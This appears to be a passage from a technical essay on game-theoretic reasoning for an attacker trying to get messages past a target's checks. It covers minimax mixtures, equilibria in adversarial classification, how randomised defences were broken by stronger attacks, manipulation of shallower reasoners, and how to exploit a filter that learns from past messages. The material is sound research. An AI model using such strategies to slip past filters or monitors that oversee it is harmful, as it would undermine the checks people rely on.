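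The timing of the adversary's choice also matters when the agent receives information before acting. Grünwald and Halpern (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, describe a game between an agent and a bookie. The agent must guess whether a quantity is 0 or 1, knowing that it is 1 with probability ⅔. Before guessing, the agent sees a clue whose connection with the quantity is unknown. If the bookie must choose that connection before the clue appears, the agent should ignore the clue and guess 1, which is wrong a third of the time. If the bookie can choose it afterwards, the agent should guess by tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time.

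Both are minimax rules, for different games. Similarly, an attacker who has just received a reply has to ask whether the target can still change its check.

### Von Neumann's theorem and Nash equilibrium

In the example, it makes no difference which side reveals its *probabilities* first. The attacker can announce 0.3 and get 0.48, or let the target announce 0.4 and get 0.48. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every finite zero-sum game. Let A be the table of the attacker's results, x the attacker's list of probabilities and y the target's. Then

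$$\max_x \min_y x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; \min_y \max_x x^{\top} A\, y$$

The attacker commits to a mixture and the target replies on the left side, and the order is reversed on the right. The left side can never be larger than the right, because moving second is never a disadvantage. Von Neumann's proof that the two sides are equal requires that the two players have exactly opposed interests and finitely many actions, can randomise, and judge a strategy by its average result. In the example, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.60 if the players don't randomise.

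An attacker who alters images has infinitely many options, so analysing this case requires a more general version of the minimax theorem. One such version requires each player's set of strategies to be convex (any blend of two strategies is also a strategy) and compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges). The payoff must also vary continuously with the players' choices, and be concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's.

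The order of moves can matter when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Suppose each player picks a number from 0 to 1, and the attacker scores the square of the distance between them. If the target moves second, it copies the attacker's number and the attacker scores 0. If it moves first, its best choice is ½, and the attacker scores ¼. The order matters here because the score is convex in the attacker's number, and the theorem requires it to be concave. The attacker can remove the difference by randomising. Choosing 0 or 1 with a fair coin toss gives an average score of at least ¼ whatever number the target picks.

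The theorem implies that a pair of minimax strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose both sides use minimax strategies in a game with value v. The attacker's strategy guarantees it at least v, and the target's strategy holds it to at most v, so the attacker gets exactly v. If the attacker alone changes strategy, the target's strategy still holds it to v or less. If the target alone changes, the attacker still gets v or more, so the target can't gain either.

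Conversely, in any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the attacker gets exactly v and both strategies are minimax. The attacker is doing as well as possible against the target's strategy, so it gets at least v. The target is conceding as little as possible against the attacker's strategy, so it concedes at most v.

This means the attacker doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the target is playing, or whether it reasons about equilibria at all. The attacker's 0.48 chance of success holds whichever check the target applies. While the attacker keeps to 0.3, both checks do equally well, so the target gains nothing by applying f1 exactly 40% of the time. But if the target drifts to 50%, an attacker who notices can send m1 every time and succeed 55% of the time.

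### When interests are not opposed

Suppose that f2 also blocks some genuine messages, and that this costs the target as much as a 0.2 chance of a successful attack. The target's total losses are then:

| | Target applies f1 | Target applies f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends m1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Attacker sends m2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In equilibrium, the attacker's mixture has to leave the target indifferent between the checks with this cost included, which now requires q = 0.5. The target still mixes at 0.4, and the attacker still succeeds 48% of the time. But q = 0.5 guarantees only a 40% success rate, which is what the attacker gets if they have overestimated the cost and the target in fact uses f2 every time.

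The minimax mixture still guarantees the attacker 0.48, but it is no longer part of an equilibrium. Against it, the target's loss is 0.48 with f1 and 0.68 with f2, so the target does better with f1. But if the target always used f1, the attacker would do better by sending m1. If using f2 added 0.8 to the target's loss, the target would never use it, and in the only equilibrium the attacker would send m1 and succeed 90% of the time, compared with 48% for the minimax mixture.

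So equilibrium and minimax, which coincide in zero-sum games, differ here. Only the equilibrium requires the attacker to know the target's costs, so Rios Insua and colleagues' objection about hidden payoffs applies to it but not to the minimax mixture.

Some games with added penalties can be converted into zero-sum games. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a defender who sorts users into attackers and normal users and is penalized for false alarms. The attacker doesn't gain from those false alarms, so the game isn't zero-sum. But the penalty depends only on the defender's choice, so adding it to the attacker's score doesn't change the attacker's incentives. The new game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria. (In the example, adding 0.2 to the attacker's score whenever the target uses f2 gives the table above, whose minimax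 mixture is the fair coin.) The conversion fails if some attacks hurt the defender badly but earn the attacker little, or the other way round.

Dritsoula and colleagues find that the defender has to randomise, but only among simple classifiers that raise the alarm when the behaviour would be worth more than some threshold to an attacker. The attacker should imitate only the parts of normal behaviour that are worth the most to it.

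Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, extend the game to a defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal and holds a prior over several types of attacker. All equilibria are still mixed, and the defender's strategy is still minimax, now for the average over types. The prior is compatible with the game because it covers only what the attacker wants, and the defender uses the game to work out what the attacker will do.

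Costs can also lead one side to give up. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) studies vehicles that train a model together while an attacker tries to corrupt their training data. Attacking and defending both have a cost. If defending costs more than it saves, the defender doesn't defend and the attacker attacks. If attacking costs more than it can ever earn, the attacker never attacks, so the defender has no reason to defend. If an attack is profitable only against an undefended system and defending saves more than it costs, both sides randomise and the attacker earns nothing on average.

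### The least favourable prior

The statistician Abraham Wald, who made the minimax criterion central to decision theory, connected it to Bayesian reasoning through the *least favourable prior*, the prior under which the best achievable result is lowest.

In the example, an attacker who gives f1 a probability of p and picks the better message expects to succeed with probability

$$\max(0.2 + 0.7p,\; 0.6 - 0.3p)$$

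This formula gives 0.60 at p = 0, 0.55 at p = 0.5 and 0.90 at p = 1. Its minimum is 0.48, at p = 0.4. The least favourable prior is the same as the target's minimax mixture because a target that concedes as little as possible minimises the same formula.

The minimax attacker therefore acts like a Bayesian who believes that the target uses f1 with probability 0.4. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that, in equilibrium, their agent's minimax rule is also the best rule for someone who believes in the average of the distributions that the bookie mixes. They add that minimax is less pessimistic than its reputation suggests, since it often leads to the same decisions as Bayesian reasoning from a prior that assumes as little as possible.

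But at p = 0.4, m1, m2 and every mixture of them score 0.48, so the prior gives the attacker no basis for choosing among them. A Bayesian with this prior could send m1 every time, and would succeed only 20% of the time against a target that noticed and adapted. At p = 0.41 the Bayesian sends m1, and at p = 0.39 sends m2. No prior over fixed checks gives the attacker a positive reason to randomise, because the expected score of a mixture is the average of its messages' scores and can't exceed the better one.

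The missing condition, from the same theorem of Grünwald and Halpern, is that every distribution the bookie uses in equilibrium has to be a worst case for the agent's rule. Here, the attacker has to do equally badly against f1 and f2, which happens only at q = 0.3. To find that value, the attacker has to work out how the target would respond to each possible q, which a prior over fixed checks doesn't take into account.

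### Do attackers and classifiers have an equilibrium?

Game-theoretic models of attacks on image classifiers have produced results that look contradictory. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that their game has no equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The defender divides the possible inputs into two classes, and the attacker can move each input a short distance, at a small penalty. Because of the penalty, the attacker moves only inputs near enough to the boundary to cross it. The defender's best reply is to change the classification in the strip where those attacks take place. This makes the old attack pointless but opens up a new one, and the cycle repeats without end.

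An attack built to work on any classifier is therefore always weaker than one built for a known classifier. Likewise, the attacker in the example, without randomising, gets 0.30 against an unknown check and 0.60 against a known one.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that an equilibrium without randomising does exist. The difference is that their attacker faces no penalty for moving inputs, even when doing so achieves nothing, and so has no reason to stop when the defender adapts. Pinot and colleagues had noticed a similar equilibrium in a simple case, but dismissed it as an artefact of an unrealistically powerful attacker. An attacker who pays for each query, or who risks detection, looks more like Pinot and colleagues' attacker.

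The classifiers available to the defender also matter. Pydi and Jog allow any division of the inputs, while the defender in the example with points on a line has only two classifiers. If that defender could also answer "minus" everywhere, the error rate would be ½ under any attack, lower than the ¾ from tossing a coin. If the attacker then moved every point to 0, neither side would have a reason to change or randomise. The target in the running example has to mix because it too has only two options, checks that are each weak against a different message.

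Meunier and colleagues prove under mild conditions that if both sides can randomise, the order of play makes no difference and approximate equilibria always exist. An exact equilibrium exists if, for instance, the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers.

But a defender may not need fresh randomness for every input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to turn a random classifier into a fixed one by making the random choices many times in advance and taking a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. With enough votes, the fixed classifier's error under attack stays close to that of the random one, and the number of votes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possible attacks.

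In some games, the attacker also gains nothing by randomising. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020), the attacker and defender shift the same input at the same time, each by a limited distance. The attacker wins if the label changes. The defender doesn't know the original input or its label, so it has to choose a shift without reference to the input.

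If the boundary between the classes is flat near every input, the attacker's best plan is the fast gradient method, which pushes the input straight towards the boundary. This is the best reply to every defence, so the attacker can be completely predictable. In the running example, this would be like one message beating the other against both checks. The defender's matching strategy is a form of randomised smoothing, which picks a random shift from those that protect the most inputs. But Pal and Vidal point out that always using one of those shifts works just as well.

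They tested the pair on small networks trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, and averaged the results over all pairs of digits. The equilibrium attack, which takes a single step along the gradient, cut accuracy to 53.3% without the defence and 71.2% with it. An attack that takes many small steps lowered accuracy less, to 71.9% without the defence and 94.0% with it. These accuracies are approximate, and the game scores attacks on a linear approximation of the network. The single step may not be the best attack on a network whose boundary curves near the data.

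### Minimax training and randomised defences in practice

Bose and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium if the class of classifiers is convex, but neural networks of a given design don't form a convex class. Other researchers have looked for conditions that networks do meet. *DUEL* (2026) sets two models against each other in reasoning about images, and shows that an equilibrium exists if the networks' weights stay within closed limits and the score varies continuously with them. But that equilibrium may require choosing at random among many versions of each network, and training produces only one version of each. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) applies von Neumann's theorem to a game in which one language model generates altered texts and another has to label them correctly. It assumes, among other conditions, that the set of texts is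 finite.

Bose and colleagues trained networks anyway. Their attack generator takes an image, its label and some random noise, and produces a slightly altered image. A classifier trains at the same time to label the altered images correctly. As the classifier gets harder to fool, the generator has to find alterations that don't depend on one network's quirks. The finished generator then attacks networks it has never queried.

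On CIFAR-10, when the targets had the same design but were trained on different data, the generator fooled them in 87.0% of attempts, against 84.0% for the best rival method. Its advantage was much larger when the targets had a different design. A generator trained against VGG-16, an older type of network, fooled ResNet-18 networks 96.1% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the best rival. The generator had less effect on a public network with strong adversarial training, raising its error rate from 12.9% on ordinary images to 21.6% on attacked ones. The best rival raised it to 17.2%.

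All of these targets were fixed, so the experiments don't test what happens when the target adapts to the generator, which is the situation minimax is meant for.

Randomised defences have been less successful, but Pinot and colleagues prove that, in their game, a suitable mixture of two classifiers beats any single one against the strongest attacker who doesn't randomise. They built such a mixture from an adversarially trained network and a second network trained on images that fool the first, using the second 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for the first network alone, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83% to 80%.

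In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the attack used in this test was too weak. It searches for the change to an image that most raises the two networks' average error score, and can end up with a compromise that fools neither. Their own attack takes the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it lowers accuracy. For one network design, a mixture of this kind scored 61.1% under the old attack and 40.7% under the new one, compared with 45.7% for a single network with adversarial training. The mixture also scored lower than the single network in tests on four other designs and three other image datasets. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) reports a similar drop with a different attack, from 60.7% to 37.4%.

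This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem assumes an attacker who makes the best reply to the mixture, and the original test didn't include one. It's as if the target in the running example had tested f2 only against m1 and concluded that 80% of attacks would fail.

Meunier and colleagues trained their mixtures against attacks on the whole mixture, and reported gains of a little over one percentage point compared with ordinary adversarial training. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four networks about twelve times. They found the experiments too computationally demanding to support precise conclusions. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag work out when a random mixture of classifiers can help and how to find the best probabilities for choosing among them. For the two-network mixture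 they examined most closely, the best probabilities were 1 and 0, which means always using the network with adversarial training.

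## Could a prior over adaptive targets replace the game?

A prior over fixed checks leaves out the target's reactions, so the obvious Bayesian reply is to put the reactions into the prior. The attacker lists candidate *strategies* instead of candidate functions. A strategy, written τ, is a rule that takes the history of messages and checks so far and gives the probability of each check in the next round. The attacker then picks the strategy σ with the best average result:

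$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, V(\sigma, \tau)$$

Here V(σ, τ) is the attacker's average success over all rounds when it uses σ against a target that follows τ. Bayes' rule works as before, with τ in place of f.

Suppose the attacker is sure the target always applies whichever check would have been better against the previous message. After m2 the target applies f1, which lets m1 through 90% of the time. After m1 it applies f2, which lets m2 through 60% of the time. From the second round on, an attacker who alternates between the messages succeeds 75% of the time. The minimax mixture succeeds 48% of the time against the same target.

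Premise 1 is false for this attacker, who expects f to depend on what the attacker does. So the case against Bayesian attackers has to rest instead on the claim that nobody can write down a good enough prior over an intelligent target's strategies. Game theorists were arguing about a version of this claim in 1982.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) explored what happens to game theory if probabilities are a player's own degrees of belief. They advise a player to estimate how likely the others' moves are and then maximise expected utility. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they held that no standard of Bayesian rationality prescribes how to form these estimates. Whether the other players are rational, or think you are, is an empirical question. Players who follow this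 advice need not end up in a Nash equilibrium.

On this view, whether a game is zero-sum hardly matters, and whether the players will meet again matters more. This makes sense for an attacker, who can't use anything learned until the second message.

Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that Kadane and Larkey were discarding information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, that limits what they will do, and we can use equilibrium concepts to work out how much. Harsanyi added that the theory can guide expectations even about players who aren't completely rational.

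Harsanyi's own way of handling uncertainty about opponents was the *Bayesian equilibrium*. According to *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, the players may be unsure of each other's attributes, but their beliefs must fit a common prior, as if someone had drawn each player at random from populations whose make-up everybody knows. Roussillon and Loiseau's defender reasons in roughly this way. It has a prior over types of attacker and uses the game to work out what each type will do.

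In the example, Harsanyi's information would set the probability of f1 at 0.4, the least favourable prior, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the messages. Kadane and Larkey's attacker can use the same information if it's true. Their disagreement with Harsanyi matters most when the attacker has little idea how the target thinks, as is normal in security.

### Modelling how the target reasons

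Rios Insua and colleagues side with the Bayesians. They trace most work on attacks against classifiers to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and co-authors, which assumed that both sides know all of each other's parameters. Later papers improved the model, but Rios Insua and colleagues know of none that dropped this assumption. Their alternative, *adversarial risk analysis*, models the conflict from one side only. That side treats the opponent as someone who maximises expected utility, puts probability distributions over the opponent's unknown utilities and beliefs, and works out what the opponent would do in each case, which gives a probability for each of the opponent's actions. They propose the method for defenders, but it works just as well for an attacker.

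Here is one step of the calculation for the attacker in the example. Let b be the probability the target assigns to the attacker sending m1. By the target's estimate, f1 lets through 0.3 + 0.6b of attacks and f2 lets through 0.6 − 0.4b, so the target chooses f1 whenever b is below 0.3. If the attacker treats every value of b from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability of f1 is 0.3. Message m1 then succeeds with probability 0.41 and m2 with probability 0.51, so the attacker sends m2 and expects to do slightly better than the minimax value of 0.48.

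The attacker may also be unsure what the target wants. Suppose f2 blocks some genuine messages, and the target's loss from this, c, could be anything from 0 to 0.4. The target now prefers f1 whenever b is below 0.3 + c. Averaged over the possible values of c, the probability of f1 rises to 0.5, and m1 becomes the better message, with a score of 0.55. The choice of message now depends on the attacker's guess about c, so the attacker at least knows to find out more about it.

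The weak point is b. If the target has a model of the attacker too, it can repeat the calculation with no cost for f2, conclude that m2 is coming, and apply f1. The attacker can allow for this by reasoning one step further, but then so can the target:

| What the attacker assumes about the target | Message sent | Success if the assumption is right | Success if the target has predicted the message |
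|---|---|---|---|
| Its forecast could be anything | m2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| It expects m2 and applies f1 | m1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| It expects m1 and applies f2 | m2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| It expects m2 and applies f1 | m1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

From the second row on, the answers are circular. Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge that spelling out what each side believes about the other can lead to an infinite hierarchy of decision problems. In practice, the analyst has to stop at some level and guess.

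### When the target reasons more deeply

An attacker who stops too early in modelling the target's reasoning can end up being manipulated. *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) studies agents with a limited depth of reasoning. The shallowest agents don't model their opponents. Agents one level up try to infer what the shallowest ones want, agents above those also model what their opponents believe, and so on. Each agent can model only opponents shallower than itself, because a model of a deeper opponent would have to contain a complete model of the agent itself.

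A deeper agent can simulate how a shallower one will react to each move and choose moves that give it false beliefs. In an earlier study by the same group, buyers pretended to want one item so that the seller would lower the price of the one they actually wanted. The seller learned from the evidence, but its prior assigned no probability to a buyer who took the seller's inferences into account.

Alon and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require the shallower agent to understand how it is being manipulated. The agent keeps checking whether the opponent's actions occur about as often as one of its models predicts, and whether its own rewards fall within the expected range. If no model passes both checks, the agent concludes that its models don't cover this opponent. It then stops choosing the best response to its beliefs and may act to hurt the opponent as a deterrent, even if this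 lowers its own reward. The checks may catch even a deceiver who knows exactly how they work, because the deceiver must eventually act out of character to profit. In tests on two games, one of them zero-sum, the mechanism reduced exploitation and made outcomes more equal.

The attacker in the first row of the table could use a check like this. After 50 messages, it expects about 26 successes. If the target has worked out its strategy, it will get only about 15, which is roughly three standard deviations too few. The attacker can then abandon its model and switch to the minimax mixture. By then it will have had about nine fewer successes than if it had mixed from the start.

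habryka considers the extreme case, an opponent who can cheaply predict everything you do, including your reactions to its own moves. Two agents can't both be in this position. If each predicted the other perfectly, each prediction would have to contain the other and the calculation would never finish. What the weaker agent can do is make prediction expensive. It can ignore sources of information that the opponent controls, remove adversaries who might study it, or behave erratically, so that the opponent has to sample its model many more times. habryka admits that this leaves out a lot, such as hiring an independent auditor.

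### The grain of truth

The regress of beliefs about beliefs is harmless if the attacker's prior gives a nonzero probability, however small, to the strategy the target will actually use. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*.

A tiny prior probability P(τ*) on the target's real strategy τ* is enough, because the attacker's forecast is a weighted average over all candidate strategies. It therefore gives every possible sequence of events at least P(τ*) times its true probability. If the other candidates predict badly, they lose weight and τ* gains it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite a bound on the total error of such forecasts that is proportional to log(1/P(τ*)), so the bound for a prior probability of one in a million is only twice the bound for one in a thousand.

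In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer built on this by considering players who repeat a game forever, see each other's actions, and always make the best response to their beliefs. If everyone's prior has a grain of truth, the players learn to predict one another, and their play comes arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which nobody could gain more than some small ε by switching strategy. Nobody has to assume equilibrium at the start. If the theorem's condition holds, Kadane and Larkey's players end up close to the equilibrium play Harsanyi wanted.

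The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other follows a *grim trigger* strategy, which cooperates until some round t (possibly never reached) or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect first. This is itself a grim trigger strategy, so both players' beliefs have a grain of truth whatever probabilities they put on the values of t. Eventually, either both cooperate forever or both defect forever.

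But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The best response to the longer list is no longer on the list. They say this is typical, because a Bayesian usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting.

Adding the missing strategy to the prior doesn't solve the problem either, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. Suppose the target's best strategy isn't in the attacker's prior, and the attacker adds it. This changes the attacker's forecasts and therefore its own best strategy, which may now be missing from the target's prior. If the target adds that strategy, its own best strategy changes too, and the attacker has to start again. They need a collection of strategies that already contains the best responses to priors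 over that collection.

### Why rational players may never learn to predict each other

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows how a sensible-looking prior fails in matching pennies. This is the coin-guessing game again, except that each player turns a penny to heads or tails, and one of them wins if the pennies match. Suppose each player believes the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and starts with an open mind about what it is. After a few rounds, each player's estimate is almost never exactly the value that would make heads and tails equally good, so each chooses one side for certain. Each predicts that the other will randomise, but both actually play heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others, depending on the history, and neither prior allows for this.

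John Nachbar's results of 1997 and 2005 show that the problem goes well beyond this prior. They apply to repeated games in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, and in which it pays to move second if nobody randomises. The example of messages and checks qualifies, since the attacker gets 0.30 moving first and 0.60 moving second. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise the result as a list of conditions that no collection of strategies can meet all at once:

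- The players learn to predict each other.
- The collection stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every strategy that randomises, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions the first had a reasonable chance of taking.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the collection.

Foster and Young's own theorem doesn't assume the players are Bayesian. They change the prizes in matching pennies from money to treats, such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like each treat, but not how much the other player does.

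Suppose for now that the players care only about the current round and that both predict well. If A is certain to play heads, B will predict this and choose the side that wins, but then A will predict B's choice and switch. No pair of certain choices is stable, so at least one player must randomise. But a rational player randomises only if both sides are worth exactly the same to them. For B to randomise when B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, B's tastes have to satisfy an exact equation involving that number. By any given round, only finitely many histories are possible, so B could have reached only finitely many forecasts. B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that they satisfy the equation for any of those forecasts is zero.

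The target in the example has the same difficulty if f2 carries a small penalty c that only the target knows. It then randomises only if it forecasts m1 with probability exactly 0.3 + c.

The full theorem also covers players who care about the future, which makes the proof much harder. It applies to two-player zero-sum games in which both players mix all their actions in every equilibrium. The payoffs shift once, at the start, by small random amounts, and the players can learn only from each other's actions. Then, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their play doesn't settle near a Nash equilibrium. The published version of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* specifies that the forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. *The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning* calls the result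 an uncertainty principle for strategic interactions.

This result has two limits. The player who fails to predict might be the target. The theorem also covers only what the players can foresee, so an outsider counting heads and tails over many rounds might still find the equilibrium frequencies. An attacker who uses the minimax mixture doesn't try to predict anything. Small errors in the payoffs are enough to ruin prediction, but they barely affect this attacker's guarantee. If each success probability in the table is off by at most 0.01, the guarantee falls from 0.48 to no less than 0.47.

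### Reflective oracles

For a long time, the only known collections of strategies with a grain of truth were toy examples like the grim triggers. Leike and colleagues found a very large collection, using an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*.

If every player's strategy is a computer program that can toss coins, one player could predict another by running the other's program. But if that program works by running the first player's program, neither ever finishes. A reflective oracle lets the players skip the simulation. For any program T, input x and number p, a program can query the oracle on whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

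Programs can also query the oracle about themselves, which can create a paradox. For example, a program could query whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A fixed answer would be false either way. The oracle therefore answers by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

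The grain of truth then takes four steps.

1. List every program that can consult the oracle. Some of them never finish on certain inputs, and the oracle fills in the missing probabilities so that each program defines a proper strategy.
2. Put a prior over the list. A program with access to the oracle can compute the resulting forecast, so the forecast is on the list too.
3. To find the best action, work out the values V(m1) and V(m2) of the two messages, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(m1) − V(m2) + 1)/2, and ask the oracle whether this is more than one half. Send m1 if it says yes and m2 if it says no.
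4. That procedure is also a program that consults the oracle. So the best response to the prior is already on the list that the prior covers.

The third step also gives a Bayesian a way to arrive at the right mixture, which a prior over fixed checks couldn't do. Suppose the attacker and the target in the example both know the game and choose by this procedure, each asking the oracle about the other. If the oracle always answered m1 for the attacker, the target would apply f2, and m1 would be the wrong answer. The only consistent solution is the pair of minimax mixtures, where both sides are exactly indifferent and the oracle chooses m1 with probability 0.3 for the attacker and f1 with probability 0.4 for the target.

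Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with priors over this collection meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game. The 2016 paper had suggested this, but Wyeth and colleagues say it neither proved the claim nor built the right class of strategies. Nachbar's result doesn't apply because the collection violates his condition on deterministic strategies. It contains a random strategy that no deterministic strategy in the collection can match in every round. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, for two reasons. Rewards in this setting must be computable, so they can't be shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can fill in probabilities so that two actions are exactly equal in value.

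If the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies where one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The second player wins a third of the time and could easily do better, but it never tries anything else because its prior assigns a very high probability to getting zero reward forever after any departure from heads. The solution is *Thompson sampling*, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then draws again. This makes players try moves they would otherwise avoid, and Leike and colleagues prove that players who use it converge to approximate equilibrium even in unknown games. Even then, the players typically don't learn how the others would have responded to moves they never make.

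No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, so an attacker could at best approximate one. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can make successive guesses at its answers that eventually come as close as you like, but nobody can tell when the guesses are good enough.

All the players also have to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify in general, though they think it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An attacker and a hostile target have no obvious reason to break ties the same way.

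### Treating one's own choice as evidence

These convergence results all concern the long run. Before the first message there is no history, so a prior over strategies reduces to a single probability for f1, and the attacker faces the original problem again. A target that anticipates the first message does so by reasoning about the attacker, and an attacker who treats its own choice as independent of the target's will fail to account for that reasoning.

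Meulemans and colleagues drop that independence. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* have beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what others will do, particularly if they resemble it, as another AI system built on the same base model would. If two identical agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each can reason that the other will choose as it does, and so cooperate.

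To give such agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles that can make predictions about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a state in which each acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. This is weaker than convergence to a Nash equilibrium, because those beliefs could be wrong about things that never get tested.

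An attacker and a target have nothing to gain from cooperating, but it still matters that the attacker's choice is evidence about the target. An attacker who treats each message as evidence that the target has applied the better check against that message sends m2 and gets 0.30. To get 0.48, the attacker has to compare *mixtures* of messages and consider what choosing each mixture implies about the target.

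### Sets of environments instead of single ones

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism* lets an agent work with an incomplete description of the target. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of ordinary hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything that could happen. The agent judges each of its strategies by the worst result anywhere in the set. Robust Markov decision processes, a tool from control theory, use sets in a similar way.

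A hypothesis can then specify what the attacker knows and leave the rest open. Suppose the attacker knows only that the target applies f1 at least half the time. The worst case for m1 is a target that applies f1 exactly half the time, so the attacker sends m1 every time and is guaranteed 0.55. If the attacker knows only that the target applies f1 at least a fifth of the time, the set includes the target's minimax mixture, and the best guarantee drops back to 0.48. The ordinary Bayesian rule is the case where the set has one member, and minimax is the case where it contains every possible target.

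The grain-of-truth condition also becomes much easier to satisfy, because the attacker only needs to have thought of some true statement about the target's strategy, not the exact strategy. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies how fast an agent can learn with hypotheses of this kind when the environment may choose from the set adversarially, in response to everything that has happened so far. It bounds the agent's losses while it learns, but doesn't address how much computation the learning takes. If the set is large because the attacker assumes very little, the guarantee may also be far below what the actual target would have allowed.

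### How much of the claim survives

A prior over sets lets the attacker hedge between the two approaches. Suppose the attacker gives probability a to the target tossing a fair coin between the checks, and 1 − a to the target knowing the attacker's mixture and choosing the worst check for it. If the attacker sends m1 with probability q, where q is at least 0.3, its score is

$$a\,(0.45 + 0.1q) + (1 - a)(0.6 - 0.4q)$$

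Raising q gains 0.1 in the first case and loses 0.4 in the second. So the attacker should send m1 every time if a is above 0.8, and otherwise use the minimax mixture of 0.3. A 21% suspicion that the target is reacting is enough to make randomising better.

An ordinary Bayesian could get the same answer by including the reacting target as one more candidate, provided the prior lets the target's check depend on q. So priors don't fail in general, but priors over fixed functions fail against targets that anticipate the attacker, and priors over strategies fail when they leave out the way the target actually reasons. The known constructions that leave out nothing relevant need an oracle or a predictor that nobody can run exactly. An attacker with an ordinary computer will have to leave something out, and the minimax mixture is a sensible fallback against a target that reasons well. It gives up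 a lot against a target with habits, where the attacker who alternated messages got 75% instead of 48%.

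## Steering a target that learns from the interaction

The attacker who got 75% by alternating messages was exploiting a target that retained only one message. Most learning targets retain more. A spam filter that retrains every night keeps changing its response function, and the emails attackers send affect how it changes. But if the retraining procedure is fixed and the attacker knows it, they can work out how any batch of emails sent today will affect the filter's behavior tomorrow. The attacker then has a planning problem, which may be hard. It isn't yet a game, because only the attacker is making choices with the other side in mind.

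### Beating a target that counts messages

Suppose the target in the example counts the messages it has received, and before each round picks the check that would have done best against all of them. Game theorists call this *fictitious play*. By the same arithmetic that gave the minimax mixture, that is f1 when m1 makes up less than 30% of past messages and f2 when it makes up more. (Assume it also applies f2 when the two are tied, and in the first round.)

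The attacker can keep the same count. When the share of m1 is below 0.3, the attacker knows f1 is coming and sends m1, which succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise f2 is coming, and the attacker sends m2, which succeeds 60% of the time. The first ten messages are m2, m1, m2, m2, m1, m2, m2, m1, m2, m2, and then the pattern repeats. Three messages in ten are m1, so the average success rate is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.69$$

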